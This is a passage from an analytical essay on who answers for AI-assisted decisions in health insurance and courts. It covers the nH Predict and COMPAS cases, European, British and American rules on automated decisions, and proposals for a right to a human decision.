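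As well as suing the doctor, a patient may be able to sue the hospital for choosing a bad program, or the company that made it. But Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) point out that developers can use their contracts to shift liability to the hospitals that buy their software, and they advise hospitals to negotiate. A fairer rule would assign liability according to control. The developer would pay for faults in the program, the hospital for giving doctors too little time to check it, and the doctor for ignoring a warning that she had time to consider.

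### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the lawsuit over Gene Lokken's care, UnitedHealth Group says its physicians never rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. But care coordinators use the program to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to be in a nursing facility, although they have the final say over the schedule. After any of those reviews, the case can go to a physician, who may end coverage. So even if a physician made every refusal, the program may have influenced when someone considered refusing.

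People normally have to finish all four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare coverage, and none of the plaintiffs had. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota let them sue anyway, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new refusal whenever a patient wins an appeal, and that it pays the few claims that get close to the end of the process. If so, hardly any patient could finish the appeals and reach a court, and the appeals process would protect the company from having to answer for its mistakes.

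The surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise about who would decide, not on whether its refusals were reasonable. In principle, the plaintiffs could therefore win or lose whether or not the refusals were medically correct. This comes close to protecting a human decision for its own sake, but only because the company promised one. Another insurer could presumably avoid the same claim by leaving that promise out of its policy documents, although the federal rules on coverage decisions would still apply.

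The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) may help the plaintiffs find out who at UnitedHealth was responsible. The company must hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and name the members of its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees would count as involved in decisions to send patients notices ending their coverage. With so many people involved, each may be able to say truthfully that someone else decided.

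Even winning the case might not compensate patients for the harm they suffered. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) gives one measure of damages as the amount customers overpaid for their plans. Under this measure, customers would be compensated for the broken promise, but a patient who went home too early and fell would get no more than one who recovered.

In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defense based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally bars damages based on the claim that a price filed with regulators should have been lower. The magistrate judge allowed the change on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denied any liability.

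In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September she told both sides to propose extensions, so a trial may come later than that. Another plaintiff, William Hull, has died, and *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asks the court to let his executors take his place.

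### Eric Loomis and the secret score

Nobody has shown that Loomis's sentence was wrong, but it would have been hard for him to find out if it was. The judge could explain the sentence but not the risk score. The company that made COMPAS could have explained the score, but it kept its method secret. Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the score, such as his criminal record, but not how much each counted.

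The Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't know much more than Loomis did about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the judges kept asking the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. COMPAS's developer had offered to file a brief, but the court refused.

The court required warnings but did not make the company disclose its method. Reports that include COMPAS scores must state, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the program wrongly rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help a defendant challenge his own score.

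The court also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but people often don't know what influenced them, as the war crimes experiment suggests, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove such a statement.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. If a faulty score had added a year to Loomis's sentence, he would have had nobody obvious to sue. The judge was immune, and the company could have said it only provided information and the judge made the decision.

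### The judges who withdrew their orders

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) listed the mistakes that lawyers had found in an opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that didn't appear in the cases it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. The other order, by Judge Henry Wingate, had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

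Both judges explained themselves in letters that October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against a policy the judge had stated only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said their staff had published an early draft by mistake before the usual checks, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight".

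Judge Neals in New Jersey had banned AI for research and drafting, and Judge Wingate's chambers in Mississippi were supposed to use it only as an aid. Neals's opinion still stood for about three weeks before a lawyer's letter exposed the errors, and Wingate's order stood for three days. In both cases the other side's lawyers noticed the problem, but someone without a lawyer might have missed it.

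In their letters, the judges put the intern and the clerk in something like a moral crumple zone. The intern and the clerk used the tools, but the court would have caught the errors if it had checked carefully. Both judges did accept responsibility for the accuracy of their opinions, and they changed their procedures. Neals put his ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each case the draft cites.

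The judges could easily reverse the faulty orders by replacing them. They fully explained the errors about three months later, after a senator questioned them. Wingate had earlier called the errors "clerical". Both judges also removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Keeping a clearly marked copy public would have addressed that reasonable concern and let people see what had gone wrong.

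Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* reported that neither judge was likely to face discipline. Lawyers who make the same mistake are treated more harshly. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) reminded judges and their staff that they are accountable for work they do with AI and cautioned them against letting it decide cases, but its guidance is temporary and consists of suggestions.

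### Which gaps law and money can close

The table returns to the woman who lost her nursing care and the man with the six-year sentence.

| Arrangement | Who can explain the mistake | Who can reverse it | Who pays | Who may face punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides alone | The physician or judge | The same person, or whoever hears an appeal | The insurer, at least for the care; usually nobody for the sentence | The physician, in theory; the judge, rarely |
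| AI advises | The physician or judge, but perhaps not the reasons for the AI's advice | The same people | As above, and possibly the AI's maker | The physician, perhaps for the AI's mistake; the judge, rarely |
| AI decides, with an appeal | The AI's makers, in part; after an appeal, the person who heard it | The person who hears the appeal | The insurer or the AI's maker; usually nobody for the sentence | A company or official who was careless |
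| AI decides finally | The AI's makers, in part | Nobody | As above | As above |

Compensation is the easiest gap to close, because a legislature can require payment without deciding who was to blame. It could compensate the man for his three extra years whether a judge or an AI system imposed them. He usually gets nothing today, for reasons that have little to do with AI. A quick appeal to someone with the power to change the result would allow wrong decisions to be reversed. Regulators can fine careless companies and withdraw bad programs. Better testing may even make AI's explanations more reliable than a judge's.

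If Tasioulas is right, these remedies don't make up for the lack of a human judgment. Even if the insurer paid the woman promptly and fixed the program, nobody would have judged her fit to go home. An appeal helps because the person who hears it becomes answerable for the result. But it does nothing for people who never appeal, and the man may spend a year in prison before anyone looks at his case.

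A human decision closes this gap only if the person affected can find out who made it, and Mrs. Kell says she couldn't. Insurers could name the doctor in every refusal letter and give patients a chance to ask questions, which would cost much less than a lawsuit. The doctor who explains a refusal doesn't have to pay if it was wrong. If the insurer paid for the program's mistakes, its doctors would have less reason to hide them.

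## What the law guarantees today

Many countries already limit what a machine may decide by itself. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds that governments governing most of the world's population have endorsed a right to a human decision. The paper distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a person, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a rule that excludes machines from certain decisions altogether. Newer laws often also require a person to oversee the system.

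An endorsement may commit a government to very little. The United States is on the paper's list, but the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which recommended letting people opt out of automated systems, had no legal force. The international lawyer Yuval Shany calls it abandoned (Shany 2025, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*).

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

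The idea of a right to a human decision goes back to a French law of 1978, according to Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights*. Its best-known successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

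Article 22's ban has three exceptions. An organization may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, so the ban becomes something close to a right of appeal.

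The rules are stricter for health data. A European insurer that wanted to let software decide without a doctor to refuse nursing care couldn't rely on its contract with the patient alone. It would need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Shany considers the exceptions too broad for a human right. He would not accept consent as enough in criminal cases or life-and-death healthcare decisions, partly because AI could manipulate people into giving it. That seems right for defendants, who have little freedom to refuse what a court offers, but less clearly right for competent patients, who can already consent to dangerous surgery.

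### When a score counts as the decision

An organization could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person act on the machine's output. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

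The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would say it had decided nothing. Eric Loomis faced much the same problem with COMPAS. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

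Courts will have to work out what counts as relying "strongly" on a score. In SCHUFA's case, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. But frequent agreement doesn't prove reliance, since the judge in Dane County usually agreed with the risk tool even when the judge couldn't see its recommendation. To measure reliance, a court would need some idea of what the person would have decided without the score.

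In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

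This comes close to full explainability, because a plausible story unrelated to the result wouldn't qualify. A company also can't withhold information just by claiming trade secrecy, as the maker of COMPAS did. It has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests. However, the law guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions. A company that puts a person in charge may therefore owe the customer less of an explanation, even if the person understands the score no better than the customer does.

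### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The maker must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

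Almost all of Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. Apart from a rule that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications, it doesn't require anyone to examine each case.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet either. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a week beforehand. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that help judges apply the law, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. A company that lawfully sells a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a diagnostic program in July 2028 and avoid Article 14 for years, though few companies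 would want to leave their software unchanged for that long.

### Changes to the GDPR, and the British alternative

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the cases in which organizations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could have called automation necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, described the change as a move away from Article 22's general ban.

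The member states seem to have been reluctant to make the change. A draft from the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop it, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). But the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027, and any part of the text could still change (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). For now, the existing Article 22 remains the law.

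Britain has already made a similar change. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organizations to automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These rules took effect in February 2026. Stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive information.

The British text defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the EU's does. It requires that there be no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone shouldn't make a decision human. Ministers can, however, make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The definition also has less effect in Britain, because for most data an organization that makes solely automated decisions only has to offer the safeguards. In the EU it would also need one of the three exceptions.

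### What American law requires of clinicians

American states have focused on refusals of care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Other states have passed similar laws, and federal rules apply to Medicare.

| Rule | What a clinician must do before care is refused |
|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances |
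| Arizona, HB 2175 | Review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on any other source |
| Texas, SB 815 | Make the refusal without an automated system deciding any part of it |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | Have some basis for the refusal other than the algorithm |
| Medicare Advantage | Review the refusal with expertise suited to the care in question |
| WISeR | Make the decision whenever the software doesn't support approval |

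California's rule resembles the design in which AI may approve care but only a human may refuse it. The clinician who refuses care must be competent in the specific clinical issues, so an eye doctor shouldn't decide whether someone can walk. California also requires insurers to give the treating doctor the name and phone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. Glennette Kell says she couldn't get that much information from UnitedHealth.

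But she and Gene Lokken had Medicare Advantage plans, where federal law overrides most state rules, so SB 1120 probably wouldn't have protected either of them even if they had lived in California. The federal rules do require insurers to base each decision on the individual patient. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone needs care, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

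WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a federal experiment that began in six states in January 2026. It extends AI-assisted advance approval to original Medicare, the part the government runs directly. Technology companies screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the treating doctor can resubmit it as often as necessary.

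The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. Medicare adjusts their pay for quality, but the clinician who is supposed to check the software works for a business that generally gains from refusals. A rule about who decides can do little to change that incentive.

Illinois went further in August 2025, with a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans, if they review and approve the plans. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients as a therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

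The Illinois law protects a human relationship as well as a human decision, and clients can't waive that protection. Shany also proposes a right to human contact in sensitive matters such as psychological treatment, but he would respect a clear preference for AI where the safeguards are good enough. His proposal is better for someone who can't afford a therapist, or who would rather tell a machine about an addiction. The Illinois law is easier to defend if many of the people who seek therapy from AI are too unwell to judge whether it is helping.

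### Rules that reserve judgment to judges

China has the broadest rule for courts. In a 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court instructed judges that AI must not replace them, however advanced it becomes. AI output is for reference only, the judge remains responsible, and users can stop using it at any time. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026), attributes China's position less to individual dignity than to legitimacy and control, since the top court wants a judge it can hold accountable when something goes wrong.

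Colombia's Constitutional Court reached a similar result based on the right to due process. A judge in Cartagena had ruled that an insurer should cover an autistic boy's treatment without charging his family the usual fees, and had included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. In decision T-323 of 2024, the Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had decided the case before consulting the chatbot. It held that AI can't replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges must be open about using it and check what it produces.

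The Colombian test depends on whether the judge reached a decision before consulting the AI. This is sensible because people who decide first are less likely to copy the AI's answer, but usually only the judge knows which came first.

Other courts rely on guidance. Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything issued in their name. The High Court of Kerala, in India, told the state's lower courts in 2025 not to use AI to reach findings or decide what to order. A judge who ignores such guidance might face discipline, but the breach doesn't necessarily give the losing party a ground of appeal.

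### Does a fair trial require a human judge?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, contains a similar guarantee. Neither article specifies that the judge must be human. Farooqui notes that European courts have not yet considered a case about an AI judge.

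Farooqui argues that both articles already require a human judge. The drafters of the European Convention took human judges for granted in 1950, and a tribunal has to hear the parties, which he thinks software can't truly do. He also cites Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judicial independence, who has written that the right to such a tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

He proposes six conditions for using AI in court:

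- A human judge makes or confirms the final decision, using their own reasoning.
- The parties know that the court used AI, and can understand how it contributed.
- They can have a human judge re-examine any decision that AI influenced.
- A law authorizes the AI, and a named judge answers for the result.
- The system is accurate, and someone has tested it for bias.
- AI does less as the stakes rise. It might make preliminary decisions in small claims, but only advise in serious criminal cases.

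These conditions are stricter than existing European law. The binding part of the AI Act classifies AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk, so the Act regulates it rather than banning it. Farooqui reads the Act as prohibiting fully automated judgments because its preamble says that the final decision must remain a human activity, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create a ban by itself.

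His answer to the possibility of better AI is weaker. He says that if AI came to reason as well as people, human review would become largely symbolic but would still be valuable and take little effort. That is hard to reconcile with his first condition, which requires judges to reach the result by their own reasoning. To do so, they would have to study the case, which takes considerable effort. Otherwise they would be acting as the rubber stamp he warns against elsewhere.

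Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, asked in his Oxford lecture *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* how a judge could check a judgment that AI had written in minutes if checking it took days or weeks. He expects that judges will often have no choice but to accept the AI's judgment.

Vos doubted then that Article 6 would help, because AI might turn out to be demonstrably fair and impartial. In a speech at Durham University the following May, Vos (2025) thought AI probably isn't an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. He argued that a machine's responses depend on its training and that it can't feel empathy or show mercy.

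The point about training is relevant to independence, because whoever trains an AI judge could influence every case at once. The point about empathy fits the wording of Article 6 less well, because a tribunal without feelings may lack something important, but that doesn't make it biased. Vos also conceded that some people might prefer to have a machine take the emotion out of a custody dispute.

He thinks a human judge who merely endorses the AI's advice could satisfy Article 6, so he has suggested a new right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents or switch off life support. He admits that it would be hard to say which decisions require empathy. "Material" may be a more useful term than "empathy" because it refers to what the judge does with the case.

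### Shany's case for a new human right

In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) argues for a right that covers far more than courts. He sets out a way to test proposed human rights, based on the reasons people gave for recognizing earlier ones. They made moral claims, showed that a problem called for the right, and pointed to broad political support. A human right must also belong to everyone, be impossible to forfeit, and place duties on states.

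Shany's moral concerns include the risk of arbitrary and discriminatory decisions and the indignity of being treated as a set of data. Existing rights address some of these concerns. For example, someone refused a benefit because of their race can already complain of discrimination. But no existing right clearly protects a person who objects only that no human made the decision, and Shany thinks this gap justifies a separate right.

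Shany's political evidence for a right to a human decision was strongest in 2023. China's data law lets people reject significant decisions made solely by automated means, and an African Union treaty with a similar right had just come into force. Shany concluded that the right was well on its way to recognition. Since then, Britain has loosened its rule on automated decisions and the European Commission has tried to loosen the EU's, so governments' support looks less secure than he expected.

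The 2025 version of the right covers consequential decisions in areas such as immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and healthcare. It also covers recommendations that officials routinely follow, an idea Shany takes from the SCHUFA judgment. Effective human oversight can satisfy the right, as can an accessible appeal to a person who can properly reconsider the case. Tasioulas, by contrast, gives priority to having a human make the initial decision.

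Under Shany's proposed bill of rights, states could limit the right to a human decision where that is lawful, necessary and proportionate, for instance to calculate taxes or issue parking tickets. The bill also includes a right of access to AI, so one patient could demand a doctor's decision and another could demand an AI's. He recommends starting with a non-binding text, which governments are more likely to accept but nobody could enforce directly.

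### A refusal in 1.2 seconds

A person can approve an AI's output without reading the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had done roughly this. The insurer's PxDx system compared the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged those that didn't match its list. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 flagged claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

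That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for the two months. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it handles common and inexpensive procedures, and that patients have already had the care by the time a doctor reviews the claim. A refusal therefore costs them money but doesn't keep them from being treated. It is still a medical decision by a doctor who hasn't looked at their records.

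The table applies each rule to a refusal made this way, assuming that the rule covers the insurer.

| Rule | Would it forbid the refusal? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, unless an exception applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Probably, because the claim involves health data, unless the conditions for such data are met |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not |
| California, SB 1120 | Yes |
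| Arizona, HB 2175 | Yes |
| Texas, SB 815 | Probably |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | Doubtful |
| Medicare Advantage and WISeR | Probably, if a regulator insists on a real review |

California's law applies most clearly to PxDx. It requires considering the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, and it covers algorithms and other software tools, so it wouldn't matter whether PxDx is AI. Nebraska's law forbids only refusals based solely on an algorithm, so an insurer could argue that its doctor agreed with the refusal. A button that lets the doctor disagree might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance but doesn't mention refusing claims.

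European data regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human review, and that the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The SCHUFA judgment supports this view. Vos repeats a French judge's warning that an official could satisfy the law by signing a long schedule of decisions prepared by a machine. This is probably too pessimistic about the law, but it is a fair warning about what could happen in practice, because nobody can enforce these standards without knowing what the reviewer did.

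A patient can't tell from a refusal letter how long the doctor spent reviewing the case. The public learned about PxDx because ProPublica obtained internal records. A regulator with the same records could have found the problem quickly, so a duty to log review times and give them to regulators might protect more patients than another definition of "meaningful" review.

A doctor who opens each file for two minutes and always agrees with the software would probably look compliant even in California. The SCHUFA test suits that case better because it is based on how strongly the decision depends on the software's output, not on how long the person took. But the doctor may always agree because the software is always right, and the logs alone wouldn't show whether that was the reason.
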